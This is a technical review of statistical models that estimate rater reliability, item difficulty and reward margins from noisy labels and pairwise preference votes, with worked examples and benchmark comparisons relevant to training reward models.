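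A confusion matrix can show more than a rater's overall accuracy. When Pullin and colleagues fitted the model to five dentists' readings of X-rays, four dentists were very good at recognising healthy teeth and less good at recognising decay, while the fifth had the opposite pattern. A report of decay from the fifth dentist is therefore weaker evidence than one from the others.

Researchers have since applied the model to many other kinds of label, including those in alignment data, but its assumption of one true answer fits some of them poorly. The algorithm infers that answer from the raters' labels and measures each rater's accuracy against it, so a careful rater with unusual tastes gets a low accuracy, just as a careless one does.

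*Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* (Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by reversing the usual roles, so that texts are the test takers and raters are the questions. Each rater has a threshold and a discrimination. Ten people labelled 3,000 social media comments about immigration as racist or not, and the number each person called racist ranged from 379 to 1,575. The model sorted the raters into two groups and gave every comment a severity score for each group. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.60, so the groups partly agreed about what is racist but differed in more than strictness.

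### What item difficulty adds

Dawid and Skene's model also assumes that a rater is equally accurate on all items of the same class. In 2009, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added item difficulty in a model called GLAD:

P(correct label) = σ(α × e)

The rater's expertise α can be any number, and a negative value describes someone who gives the wrong label more often than the right one. The item's ease e is always positive. As e approaches zero, even an expert's chance of labeling the item correctly approaches one half.

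One of their simulations shows why this matters. Fifty simulated raters labelled 1,000 images, half of them easy and half hard. Everyone was right about the easy images. On the hard ones, good raters were right 95 percent of the time and bad raters 54 percent. Majority voting mislabelled 11.2 percent of the images, Dawid and Skene's model 8.4 percent and GLAD 4.5 percent. (The paper gives the ratio of good to bad raters as 25 to 1, but it must have been the reverse, since 48 good raters would almost never lose a vote.)

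Dawid and Skene's model averages over easy and hard images, so a bad rater appears to be 77 percent accurate and a good one 97.5 percent. At those rates, one vote from the good rater should count as much as three from bad raters, but on the hard images, where the votes conflict, it should count as much as eighteen.

The gain on real images was smaller. Twenty crowdworkers judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs showed real enjoyment. GLAD matched the experts' verdict on 78 percent of the photographs and majority voting matched it on 72 percent, a difference of ten photographs.

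Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, combine Dawid and Skene's raters with a fuller set of item properties:

P(correct label) = λ + (1 − λ) × σ(a(α − b))

Each rater has two values of α, one for positive items and one for negative items. Each item has a difficulty b, a discriminativeness a and a guessability λ, the chance of getting it right by guessing. When λ = 0, a rater with α = 1 is right only 12 percent of the time on an item with b = 3 and a = 1. The model can therefore describe items that mislead most raters, whereas in GLAD a hard item only makes them guess.

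The researchers fitted 18 versions of the model, with different parts switched off, to two datasets. In one, five dentists had each checked roughly 4,000 X-rays for early tooth decay. In the other, nearly 200 crowdworkers had each judged whether the first sentence implied the second in some of about 3,000 sentence pairs.

They tested each version with posterior predictive checks. These use the fitted model to simulate new datasets and compare them with the real one, here by the number of positive votes per rater and per item. A p-value near zero means that the simulations hardly ever resemble the real data. A second test scored how well each version predicted ratings left out of the fit, with higher scores being better. The results for the X-rays were:

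| Model | Votes per rater (p) | Votes per X-ray (p) | Predictive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene | 0.462 | below 0.001 | −8,750 |
| With difficulty | 0.468 | 0.218 | −8,699 |
| With difficulty and discriminativeness | 0.046 | 0.289 | −8,697 |
| With all three item properties | 0.120 | 0.010 | −8,679 |

Dawid and Skene's model predicted too many split votes because it ignored differences in item difficulty. If five raters are each right 80 percent of the time on every item, all five are right 33 percent of the time. If they are each right 99 percent of the time on half the items and 61 percent on the other half, their average accuracy is still 80 percent, but all five are right 52 percent of the time.

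Han and colleagues count all three versions with item properties as passing, but only the one with difficulty alone has both p-values above the usual 0.05. Difficulty therefore accounts for most of the improvement, and the evidence for the other two properties is weaker. Some simpler versions, with a single accuracy per rater, had much better predictive scores than any in the table (up to −8,193) but failed the check on votes per X-ray.

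On the sentence pairs, no version reproduced the votes per item well, and adding item properties to Dawid and Skene's model slightly worsened its predictive score. Han and colleagues note that the crowdworkers who rated these pairs were more numerous than the dentists, judged fewer items each and included more people whose answers were unrelated to the item. Preference datasets often resemble the crowdworkers' data more than the dentists'. Many also have only one vote per comparison, too few to estimate each comparison's difficulty separately. Han and colleagues suggest predicting item properties from known features instead, but did not test this.

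For comparisons whose labels have no natural order, such as a choice between two brands, they recommend one accuracy per rater instead of two. The same applies to a choice between responses A and B, unless raters tend to favour whichever response they see first.

### What makes a comparison difficult

In preference data, "difficulty" can mean that the two responses are close in quality. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) reviews several models that add rater competence to paired comparisons. Let γ_s be the competence of rater s, and let Δ be the first response's quality minus the second's. If the rater prefers the first response with probability σ(γ_s Δ), then they pick the better response with probability σ(γ_s |Δ|). This is GLAD's formula, with |Δ| as the ease of the item. The Bradley–Terry model already treats a close pair as hard, so a second parameter for closeness would add nothing.

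*DualEval* uses difficulty in a related way. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DualEval*, estimate the abilities of 18 language models from benchmark questions and open-ended prompts together. Each model has a chance of success p = σ(a(θ − b)) on each prompt, and the probability that model i's response beats model j's is

P(i preferred to j) = σ(g × (p_i − p_j))

where g is a fitted scale with a default of 4. Take two models with abilities of 2 and 1, and prompts with a = 2. If the prompt's difficulty is 1.5, the better model's response wins 86 percent of the time. If the difficulty is −3, both models almost certainly succeed and the result is a coin toss. Difficulty here belongs to the task set for the language models, and it affects votes only by changing the gap between their responses.

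The method is useful for choosing prompts. In the three subject areas that included benchmark questions, the most informative 10 percent of items reproduced the full ranking with a rank correlation of at least 0.95. The method does not address rater noise, because its preference data come from a reward model's scores instead of individual people's votes. On everyday prompts without benchmark answers, the rankings produced with two different reward models had a correlation of only 0.25.

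A comparison can also be hard to judge when one response is much better. Suppose a user asks for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller. Both responses are long and fluent, but one gives a dose ten times too high. Anyone who looked up the dose would choose the correct response, so a margin of 4, which gives that response a 98 percent chance of winning, seems reasonable. Most raters do not look it up. If the difficulty of checking divides the margin by 8, the correct response wins with probability σ(4/8), or 62 percent. Two thank-you notes that differ slightly in warmth, with a margin of 0.5 and nothing to check, would also split 62 to 38.

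The votes are the same in both cases, so a standard reward model would learn a margin of 0.5 for each and penalize a dangerous error no more than a minor flaw. Votes from raters who checked the dose would reveal the larger margin.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) states the problem formally. It divides the difference in rewards by the prompt's noise scale, so multiplying both by the same number leaves every probability unchanged. Binary votes therefore determine only the ratio. The noise scale can have a large effect. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calculates that doubling it reduces the share of correct labels for a pair from 90 percent to 75 percent.

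Dividing the margin by a positive noise scale can weaken a preference but not reverse it. If a dangerous answer sounds more authoritative, most raters may choose it even when the margin favors the safer answer. The noise scale can't account for that result, but Han and colleagues' difficulty parameter can, because it allows accuracy to fall below one half.

Economists have studied what makes options hard to compare. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) proposes that, for the same difference in value, options are easier to compare when their features are more similar. If the two painkiller answers differed only in the dose, raters would notice the difference at once and might check it. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) discusses whether the difficulty of a comparison behaves like a distance. If it does, and A is easy to compare with B and B with C, then there is a limit to how hard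 A and C can be to compare. Testing this requires the same options to appear in several comparisons, which is rare in preference datasets.

Difficulty also depends on who is judging. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted separate many-facet models to ratings of 1,600 news summaries by eight people and 17 small language models. They called a rating task hard if scores were far from the many-facet model's predictions, which accounted for the summary's quality, the rater's severity and the criterion. Estimates of quality from the three expert raters and the larger language models had a rank correlation of 0.69, but even between these two groups the correlation for hardness was only 0.09.

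The language models had particular trouble judging consistency, meaning whether a summary's facts match the article. By this measure, 75 percent of the consistency tasks were hard for them and 51 percent were hard for people. For coherence, the figures were 35 percent for the language models and 57 percent for people. Cong and colleagues warn that flaws in the fitted model can also cause large deviations, so the measure is only a rough guide to difficulty. Even so, a developer who used AI judges to find the hard comparisons in a dataset could easily miss those that human raters find hard.

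## Giving each rater a reliability parameter

Having raters compare responses instead of scoring them cancels out harshness but not carelessness. GLAD handles carelessness in ordinary labels by estimating a reliability parameter for each rater from those labels. Researchers have added such a parameter to the Bradley–Terry model in two main ways, based on different assumptions about the mistakes an unreliable rater makes.

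### Errors that persist and errors that fade

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, proposed a model called Crowd-BT. A rater forms a preference according to the Bradley–Terry formula and then sometimes reports the opposite. If η_s is the probability that rater s reports the preference correctly,

P(rater s prefers A to B) = η_s × σ(Δ) + (1 − η_s) × σ(−Δ)

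A rater with η_s = 1 follows the standard model, one with η_s = 0.5 is guessing, and one with η_s = 0 always reports the reverse.

The other approach multiplies the margin by the rater's reliability γ_s:

P(rater s prefers A to B) = σ(γ_s Δ)

*Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2019) derives this formula by assuming that raters perceive each item's score with a random error, which is larger for raters with a small γ_s. The resulting model, called HBTL, is close to TrueSkill with a separate β for each rater. A version with normally distributed errors is called HTCV. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* uses the same formula as HBTL but fits it with a different algorithm, BoRaEM.

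The two approaches give similar predictions for close pairs but different ones for easy pairs. The table shows how often a rater picks the better response. The values of η and γ make the two unreliable raters equally accurate at a margin of 1.

| Margin | Standard model | Crowd-BT, η = 0.8 | Scaled margin, γ = 0.57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 64% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 76% |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 91% |
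| 8 | over 99.9% | 80% | 99% |

Suppose the last row is a pair in which one response answers the question and the other is in the wrong language. The Crowd-BT rater still picks the wrong-language response 20% of the time, while the rater with the scaled margin picks it about 1% of the time.

A rater who clicks without reading makes errors at the same rate on every pair, while one who reads but misses fine differences makes errors mainly on close pairs. Most raters probably do some of both. Gupta and Narayanan (2018), in *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators*, start with a constant "probability of flipping" for each rater and then let that probability vary with the pair.

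A misclick on an obvious pair can also do much more harm in the scaled model than in Crowd-BT. In Crowd-BT, a vote from a rater with η = 0.8 can change the odds by at most a factor of 4 (0.8/0.2). The scaled model has no such limit. If the margin is either +8 or −8, a vote from the rater with γ = 0.57 changes the odds by a factor of 96.

Jin and colleagues prefer the scaled model because it extends naturally to raters who rank three or more items at once. Both models allow for raters who vote in reverse, perhaps because they misread which button means "better". A rater with a large negative γ is as informative as a good one, because the model can reverse their votes.

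### One careful vote against three careless ones

Suppose the margin between responses A and B is either +2 or −2, and the two are equally likely before anyone votes. Rater s picks A with probability σ(2γ_s) if the margin is +2 and σ(−2γ_s) if it is −2. The ratio of these probabilities is e^(2γ_s), so a vote for A adds 2γ_s to the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) that A is better, and a vote for B subtracts the same amount.

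One rater with γ = 1 picks A, and three raters with γ = 0.25 pick B. The log-odds are

2 × 1 − 3 × (2 × 0.25) = 0.5

which gives A a 62 percent chance of being the better response. A majority vote would have recorded B. The standard Bradley–Terry model, which in effect sets every γ to 1, would give A a chance of only 2 percent. If a fourth rater with γ = 0.25 also picked B, the odds would be even.

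However, a low γ does not always reduce a rater's influence. In a reward model trained with the scaled formula, each vote moves the margin Δ towards the chosen response with a gradient of γ_s × (1 − σ(γ_s Δ)). At a margin of 0, the gradient is 0.5 for a rater with γ = 1 and 0.125 for one with γ = 0.25. If the margin already favours the chosen response by 4, the gradients are 0.018 and 0.067, so the less reliable rater's vote has more influence. As in TrueSkill, the same win rate implies a wider margin when the judgments are noisier.

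### Estimating rewards and reliabilities together

In practice, nobody knows in advance which rater has a γ of 1 and which has 0.25. BoRaEM therefore alternates between estimating the rewards and estimating the reliabilities, much as Dawid and Skene's algorithm does with true labels and error rates.

Let d_i be the current reward of the response the rater chose in comparison i, minus the current reward of the one they rejected. d_i is negative when the rater chose the response with the lower reward.

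1. Set every reward to 0 and every reliability to 0.8.
2. For each comparison, calculate x_i = γ_s d_i and the weight κ_i = tanh(x_i/2) / (2x_i). The weight is 0.25 when x_i is 0 and falls as x_i moves away from 0, reaching 0.12 at 4.
3. Keep the reliabilities fixed, and find the rewards that maximise the sum over all comparisons of ½γ_s d_i − ½κ_i γ_s² d_i².
4. Keep the rewards fixed, and set each rater's reliability to γ_s = ½Σd_i / (Σκ_i d_i² + 1), with both sums over that rater's comparisons.
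5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several times, rescale the rewards to a standard average and spread, and return to step 2. Stop when the fit no longer improves.

The weights in step 2 come from Pólya–Gamma augmentation, which replaces the logistic curve with a parabola. Step 3 then requires only solving a set of linear equations, and step 4 requires a single division. The paper's listing puts step 4 before step 3, but that order cannot work from the stated starting point, where every reward is 0. Step 4 would set every reliability to 0, and nothing would change after that.

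Suppose a rater has judged ten pairs, each with a reward gap of 1, and picked the higher-scoring response in eight. The sum of d_i is 8 − 2 = 6. With κ at about 0.24, the new reliability is 3 / (2.4 + 1), or about 0.89. A rater who picked the higher-scoring response in five of the ten would get 0.

The 1 in the denominator of step 4 comes from a normal prior on reliability with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This prior keeps the reliability of a rater with few votes close to 0. But a rater whose only vote goes against the current rewards by a gap of 1 gets a reliability of about −0.4. In the next round, the model counts that vote as evidence for the response the rater rejected. A prior centred on a positive value would make this less likely.

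*Finding the Signal in the Spam* proves that BoRaEM's fit improves with every round, though it may stop at a solution that isn't the best. Another theorem limits how far each round's solution can be from the best one for that round, but it assumes that all rewards lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Under that assumption, even the best response would beat the worst only 55 percent of the time, so the theorem has little bearing on ordinary preference data. BoRaEM's practical advantage is speed. On a dataset of 250,249 comparisons, it took about 7 seconds, compared with 83 for HBTL and 138 for Crowd-BT.

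### A stronger prior on the raters

Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, propose a Bayesian model called BBQ. With probability q_s, a rater judges according to the Bradley–Terry formula, and otherwise they flip a coin:

P(rater s prefers A to B) = q_s × σ(Δ) + (1 − q_s) × ½

BBQ's rater model is Crowd-BT in another form. A rater who guesses 40 percent of the time (q = 0.6) produces the same distribution of votes as one who reports the reverse of their preference 20 percent of the time (η = 0.8), because half of the guesses match the rater's preference anyway. BBQ does not allow q to be negative, so it cannot describe a rater who reverses their preference more than half the time.

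The main difference is in the priors. BBQ's prior for each rater is equivalent to ten earlier votes, nine of them real judgments. For each new vote, the algorithm calculates the probability w that it was a real judgment and not a coin flip:

w = q_s p / (q_s p + (1 − q_s)/2)

Here p is the Bradley–Terry probability of the rater's choice. For a rater with q = 0.8, w is 0.88 if they chose a response with a 90 percent chance of winning, and 0.44 if they chose the other one. The algorithm then refits the item scores, weighting each vote by w. To update each rater's q, it adds 9 to the sum of their w values and divides the result by their number of votes plus 10.

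BBQ therefore discounts individual surprising votes as well as unreliable raters. It also gives much more cautious estimates than BoRaEM for raters with little data. In this example, q is 0.86 for a rater whose only vote was surprising and 0.90 for a rater whose only vote was expected.

BBQ also puts intervals around the item scores. Aczel and colleagues tested the intervals by simulating votes on two items of equal quality and counting how often the 99 percent intervals failed to overlap. This happened slightly less than 1 percent of the time with BBQ and Crowd-BT, as intended, and about 0.1 percent of the time with a Bayesian Bradley–Terry model without rater terms. The simulation is a weak test of the rater model because, when two items are equally good, careful and careless raters are both equally likely to choose either one. It therefore does not show whether the intervals are right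 when raters differ.

### Raters who favour one side of the screen

A single reliability number cannot represent someone who tends to pick whatever is on the left. FactorBT, a model by Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, replaces BBQ's coin flip with a habit:

P(rater s prefers A to B) = c_s × σ(Δ) + (1 − c_s) × σ(b_s x)

Here c_s is the probability that the rater actually judges the pair, x is 1 if A is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and b_s is the strength of the rater's preference for the left. The full model can include several features of this kind at once, for example position and the background design of a web page.

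Suppose a rater judges the responses in 70 percent of comparisons and in the rest picks the left-hand one nine times out of ten. If A is better by a margin of 1, this rater picks it 78 percent of the time when it is on the left and 54 percent when it is on the right. Crowd-BT would treat this difference as noise, but FactorBT can use it, because a vote for the right-hand response is better evidence than a vote for the left-hand one. If the two responses seemed equally good beforehand, the probability that the rater was judging is 92 percent after a vote for the right-hand response and 56 percent after a vote for the left-hand one.

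In a simulation, FactorBT's estimates correlated with the true values at 0.92 for the item scores, 0.81 for the parameter underlying c_s, and only about 0.5 for the strength of two biases. FactorBT was therefore better at identifying biased raters than at measuring each bias.

Bugakova and colleagues also used real comparisons in which crowdworkers had judged which of two passages was harder to read. They added artificial raters who always chose the first passage, up to one for each real worker. Only FactorBT's accuracy remained stable. In another test, workers compared Google's first page of search results with the fifth page from Yandex, a Russian search engine. Google should win easily, but once the researchers had added enough raters who always chose the page on the left, Crowd-BT ranked Yandex's page higher. With a mixture of these raters and others who always favoured Yandex, however,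 Crowd-BT was more stable than FactorBT on a second set of search results, which the researchers do not explain.

FactorBT requires features unrelated to quality, such as a response's position on the screen, provided the developer recorded it. Length doesn't qualify, because a rater who keeps choosing the longer response may prefer more detail.

### Faces and reading passages

The best public tests use questions with known answers. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* compares the models on two such datasets. In FaceAge, 4,091 workers made 250,249 judgments about which of two photographed people was older. In the reading data, 624 workers made 11,763 judgments about the difficulty of passages. The table gives Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that a method puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order.

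| Method | FaceAge | Reading passages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 0.5754 | 0.3407 |
| FactorBT | 0.5785 | 0.3676 |
| Crowd-BT | 0.5787 | 0.3779 |
| HBTL | 0.5793 | 0.3688 |
| BoRaEM | 0.5795 | 0.3698 |

On FaceAge, the best rater model correctly orders only about two more pairs per thousand. The dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed test questions with large age gaps, so few bad raters remained. On the reading passages, the gain is about twenty pairs per thousand.

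Kendall's tau probably understates how much rater models can improve a reward model. Tau measures only the order of the items, which can stay much the same when careless votes compress the margins between them. A reward model also needs accurate margins, and none of these tests measures them.

Jin and colleagues tested the same reading data and got a tau of 0.347 for plain Bradley–Terry, 0.374 for Crowd-BT and 0.376 for HBTL, after tuning each method against the known reading levels. Rater models improved tau by about 0.03 in both studies, but the studies differ on which rater model is better. We therefore can't tell from the reading data whether careless raters make errors at a constant rate or make fewer on easy pairs.

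In a third dataset, 199 workers each compared the populations of 16 pairs of countries from a set of 15. Plain Bradley–Terry ordered 92 of the 105 possible pairs correctly, Crowd-BT 93 and HBTL 94.

The differences grow when researchers add bad raters. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* adds artificial raters to FaceAge until they make up 44 percent of all raters. These raters click at random, always choose the same side, or reverse every answer, and one version of the test mixes all three types. BoRaEM, HBTL and HTCV hold up best, followed by Crowd-BT and FactorBT, while plain Bradley–Terry gets substantially worse.

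Jin and colleagues simulated 20 items and nine raters, three of them ten times as reliable as the other six. Plain Bradley–Terry reached a tau of 0.77, and HBTL reached 0.85. When they made a third of the raters vote in reverse, Bradley–Terry's tau fell to 0.44, while HBTL's stayed at 0.85.

These results show that the models can cope with the kinds of bad rater they were designed for. Artificial spammers are easy to describe with one number because they behave the same way on every comparison, while real people's carelessness is likely to vary more.

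### Ranking AI models

Aczel and colleagues tested BBQ on several datasets of human judgments about AI systems. They collected one themselves to study differences between raters. In 4,074 comparisons, 112 people judged which of two compressed images looked more like the original. The images came from 28 entries, one of which was the original image. Fifty of the raters had passed tests of their eyesight and screens, and the other 62 had failed these tests or not taken them.

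The researchers repeatedly drew random samples of the raters and checked how often each method picked the same best entry as it did with the full data:

| Raters | Bradley–Terry without rater terms | Crowd-BT | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened | 98.9% | 98.6% | 99.8% |
| Unscreened | 24.3% | 33.2% | 61.9% |
| All | 75.1% | 85.3% | 99.3% |

This measures whether a method gives stable answers, not whether they are right. One check on correctness is whether the method ranks the original image first, since no other image can look more like the original. Only BBQ did so with the unscreened raters' votes.

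BBQ and Crowd-BT have equivalent formulas for any rater who does better than chance, so BBQ's advantage probably comes from its priors and its fitting method. Aczel and colleagues suggest that Crowd-BT performed poorly because most of these raters made fewer than 40 comparisons.

The table also supports screening raters. The two groups cast almost the same number of votes, yet the model without rater terms was far more stable with screened raters than BBQ was with unscreened ones. BBQ's benefit was that the researchers could keep the unscreened votes. Adding them to the screened votes left BBQ's choice of best entry about as stable as before and raised the average tau for the whole ranking from 0.913 to 0.927.

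When the raters are all good, the extra parameters add little. On a dataset with five very careful raters, the model without rater terms had a tau of 0.946 and BBQ had 0.936. On HUMAINE, a dataset of 105,220 votes comparing language models, the model without rater terms had 0.944 and BBQ had 0.946.

*am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Elo ratings used on public leaderboards of language models. Ordinary Elo ratings depend on the order in which votes arrive, so the paper first replaces the running updates with a single fit to all the votes. It then replaces the constant in Elo's formula with an ability parameter for each rater, which plays the same role as γ_s.

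The test of am-ELO started with 33,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. Estimates for people with few votes are unstable, so the test excluded everyone with fewer than 50. That left 42 raters and 4,321 votes, or 13 percent of the data. On those votes, am-ELO predicted slightly better than Elo. Its mean squared error was 0.121, compared with 0.124 for Elo, and its AUC was 0.758, compared with 0.749. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher predicted probability to a randomly chosen win than to a randomly chosen loss. The 0.009 gain in AUC is only slightly larger than the reported margin of error of 0.007.

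Liu and colleagues then altered the votes of up to half the raters. They report that am-ELO reduced the resulting inconsistency in the rankings to 30 percent of Elo's level and identified the altered raters with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of about 90 percent. Real careless raters would be harder to find. In the "random" version of the test, a win for one model always became either a tie or a win for the other, so the altered votes tended to contradict the truth and gave those raters negative abilities. Raters who clicked at random would have abilities near 0, and about half of them would get slightly positive estimates.

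Liu and colleagues suggest removing raters with low estimated ability and paying the rest according to their estimated ability. But they acknowledge that this estimate mostly measures how well a rater agrees with the other raters.

Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025) interpret a similar parameter differently in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*. Eight mental health experts rated possible answers to deliberately ambiguous questions, such as whether to admit a patient against their will. The researchers converted the ratings into comparisons and fitted a Bradley–Terry model with an offset and a slope for each expert. The slope multiplies the margin, as γ_s does. They assume that most differences between the experts are legitimate, because some apply stricter standards than others. But a smaller slope gives an expert less influence on a close question, whether the cause is carelessness or an unusual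 but considered opinion.

### When there are too few votes per rater

Rater models need enough votes from each person to separate good raters from bad ones. If every margin is 1 and the rewards are already known, 20 votes from a rater whose true γ is 1 give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.5, so this rater is hard to distinguish from someone who guesses. Reducing the standard error to 0.16 takes about 200 votes. In practice the rewards are also uncertain, which makes γ harder to estimate.

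In simulations, estimating reliabilities from too little data made rankings less accurate. When Jin and colleagues gave all nine raters the same reliability and about 76 votes each, plain Bradley–Terry had a tau of 0.820, HBTL 0.807 and Crowd-BT 0.803. With about 304 votes each, the differences almost disappeared.

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* reports a similar pattern for 500 simulated workers with reliabilities from 0 to 1. The simulations started at four votes per worker, and plain Bradley–Terry was more accurate than the rater models when votes were scarce. The rater models looked much better in the paper's main simulation, where reliabilities ranged from −1 to 1. But the average reliability there is 0, so the pooled votes contain almost no information about which item is better, and a model that ignores differences between raters is bound to fail.

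A rater model is therefore most useful when raters differ widely and each has judged many pairs. The workers in the reading data averaged only 19 votes each, but the models still helped, presumably because some workers were much worse than others. With few votes per rater, a prior like BBQ's is safer than a free estimate because it treats people as reliable until there is considerable evidence against them. Dropping raters with few votes, as Liu and colleagues did, also protects the estimates but can discard most of the data.

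In all of these experiments, the same faces, passages or AI systems appear in many comparisons, so each vote can be checked against a score based on many others. A further problem with preference datasets is that most responses appear only once. If each response had its own reward, the model could fit any single vote perfectly by adjusting that reward, and the vote would provide no information about the rater.

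Gupta and Narayanan avoid this problem by predicting the true order of each pair from the items' features. Like Dawid and Skene's algorithm, theirs alternates between two steps, but it combines the votes with this prediction to estimate the true order, then updates the prediction rule along with each rater's probability of flipping that order. The same idea works for a reward model, which can compare a rater's votes with what it has learned from similar texts.

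The estimate of a rater's reliability then depends on how good the reward model is. Suppose the reward model has learned to favour fluent, confident answers but can't detect a wrong dose of a painkiller. A rater who looks up the doses will often vote against its predictions, and the fit will give that rater a low reliability γ.

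## What the labels alone cannot tell apart

A better reward model could correct the low reliability estimated for the rater who looks up the doses. Other errors would remain even with unlimited votes and a perfect fit, because different combinations of rewards and reliabilities predict the same votes. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given design would determine it uniquely. Otherwise, its estimate depends on a convention or a prior, and the developer needs to know what that choice assumes.

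### Scale and sign

In the scaled model, the votes depend only on γ_s Δ, the product of reliability and margin. Multiplying every reward by a constant c and dividing every reliability by c changes nothing:

(γ_s/c) × (c r_A − c r_B) = γ_s × (r_A − r_B)

A rater with γ = 1 picks A 73 percent of the time at a margin of 1, and so does a rater with γ = 0.25 at a margin of 4. Setting c = −1 flips the sign of every γ and every margin. This reverses every ranking and turns every good rater into one who tends to pick the worse item, but the predicted votes stay the same.

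*Finding the Signal in the Spam* fixes the scale by convention. After each round, BoRaEM centres the rewards on 0, rescales them to a root-mean-square of 1 and adjusts the reliabilities to compensate. This is harmless within one connected dataset, because the ratio between two raters' reliabilities does not depend on c, but it can distort comparisons between datasets. A rater whose true γ is 1 would get 0.5 on a dataset of similar responses, where the true spread of the rewards is 0.5, and 2 on a dataset where it is 2. A developer could instead set the average reliability in each dataset to 1, but that assumes the two groups of raters are equally careful. A prior that makes large reliabilities improbable also fixes the scale, but that scale comes from the prior and not from the votes.

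The same ambiguity can arise within a dataset. Suppose one team labels only medical prompts, another labels only poetry prompts, and the votes on the poetry prompts are closer to even. The poetry team may be less reliable, or the poems it compares may be closer in quality. Having a few people label both kinds of prompt would put the two teams' votes on a common scale, provided those people are equally reliable on both.

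*Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) defines identifiability relative to the comparison graph, which links items that were compared with each other, and to the features if the model uses them. Preference data rarely link responses to different prompts, so adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt would not change the probability of any vote. We therefore cannot tell from the votes whether a reward of 3 on one prompt is better than a reward of 2 on another.

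Rescaling leaves the sign undetermined. BoRaEM's prior treats γ and −γ alike, so its positive starting values determine the sign. This assumes that most of the voting is better than chance. BBQ makes the same assumption about every rater by ruling out negative values. The assumption is safe for most whole datasets, but less so for an isolated block of specialist prompts on which most raters share a misconception.

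Crowd-BT has the same mirror-image solution, since reversing the rewards and replacing each η_s with 1 − η_s leaves the likelihood unchanged. But its scale is identifiable in principle. Because η caps a rater's accuracy, it can be estimated from votes on clear pairs, while close pairs are much less informative. At a margin of 2, Crowd-BT with η = 0.8 and the scaled model with γ = 0.57 predict accuracies of 73 and 76 percent, and telling them apart takes roughly a thousand votes.

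### Reward models that predict a variance

Some reward models give each response a variance as well as a mean, in the hope that the variance will represent disagreement. A Gaussian reward model treats the value of a response on any one occasion as a draw from a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s. The probability that A wins is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

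where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that two changes leave these probabilities as they were. One adds a constant to every mean, and the other multiplies all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number.

As with TrueSkill's β, more noise implies a wider gap for the same vote. A 70 percent vote is consistent with means that are 0.74 apart if both standard deviations are 1, and 7.4 apart if both are 10. The two models fit the vote equally well, but in the first, A and B are similar responses that raters perceive consistently, and in the second, they are very different responses that raters perceive erratically.

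The Bradley–Terry model avoids this ambiguity by fixing the noise at one level for every pair, so only the difference in means can explain how much raters disagree about a pair. Letting the noise vary between pairs removes that assumption but adds no information for separating noise from the difference in means. If a response appears in many comparisons, its results can show that it varies more than other responses do. If it appears in only one, the model must estimate a difference in means and two variances from a single vote share.

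A fitted noise level can also depend on things other than noise. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* shows that differences in response length can change its fitted scale even when preference strength is unchanged. The paper does not interpret that scale as annotation noise.

### Two quality thresholds

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* resolves the ambiguity with extra judgments about single responses. Each response gets two yes-or-no labels, called anchors, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. The proof that these are enough takes four steps:

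1. Under the Gaussian model, a judgment places the response above threshold k with probability q_k = Φ((r − τ_k)/s).
2. Inverting Φ gives z_k = Φ⁻¹(q_k), so r − τ₁ = s z₁ and r − τ₂ = s z₂.
3. Subtracting one equation from the other gives s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂).
4. Substituting this value back gives r = τ₁ + s z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are −1 for "acceptable" and 1 for "good". Raters call response X good in half of all judgments and at least acceptable in 84 percent, so z₂ is 0 and z₁ is about 1. That gives a mean r = 1 and s = 2. They also call response Y good in half of all judgments, but at least acceptable in 98 percent, so its r is also 1 but its s is only about 1. The share of "good" judgments alone could not distinguish the two responses.

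The developer has to choose τ₁ and τ₂ because their values set the units, and they must mean the same thing for every response. If they are close together, the two labels nearly repeat each other, and if they are extreme, almost every response falls on the same side.

The researchers built their reward models from Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, adding one output for the mean and one for the variance. They trained both outputs jointly on people's vote shares and the anchors. Existing datasets have no suitable anchors, so the researchers scored each response with either Skywork, an existing reward model, or a DeepSeek language model used as a judge. They then cut the scores at a low and a high quantile.

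The table shows the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter models on RewardBench, where each pair has an established better answer, and on PPE-P, which consists of human votes.

| Reward model | RewardBench, trained on MultiPref | RewardBench, trained on HelpSteer3 | PPE-P, trained on MultiPref | PPE-P, trained on HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry on vote shares | 71.7% | 79.4% | 59.3% | 60.9% |
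| Gaussian, no anchors | 73.2% | 78.7% | 57.7% | 60.3% |
| Gaussian, anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 83.8% | 58.2% | 61.4% |

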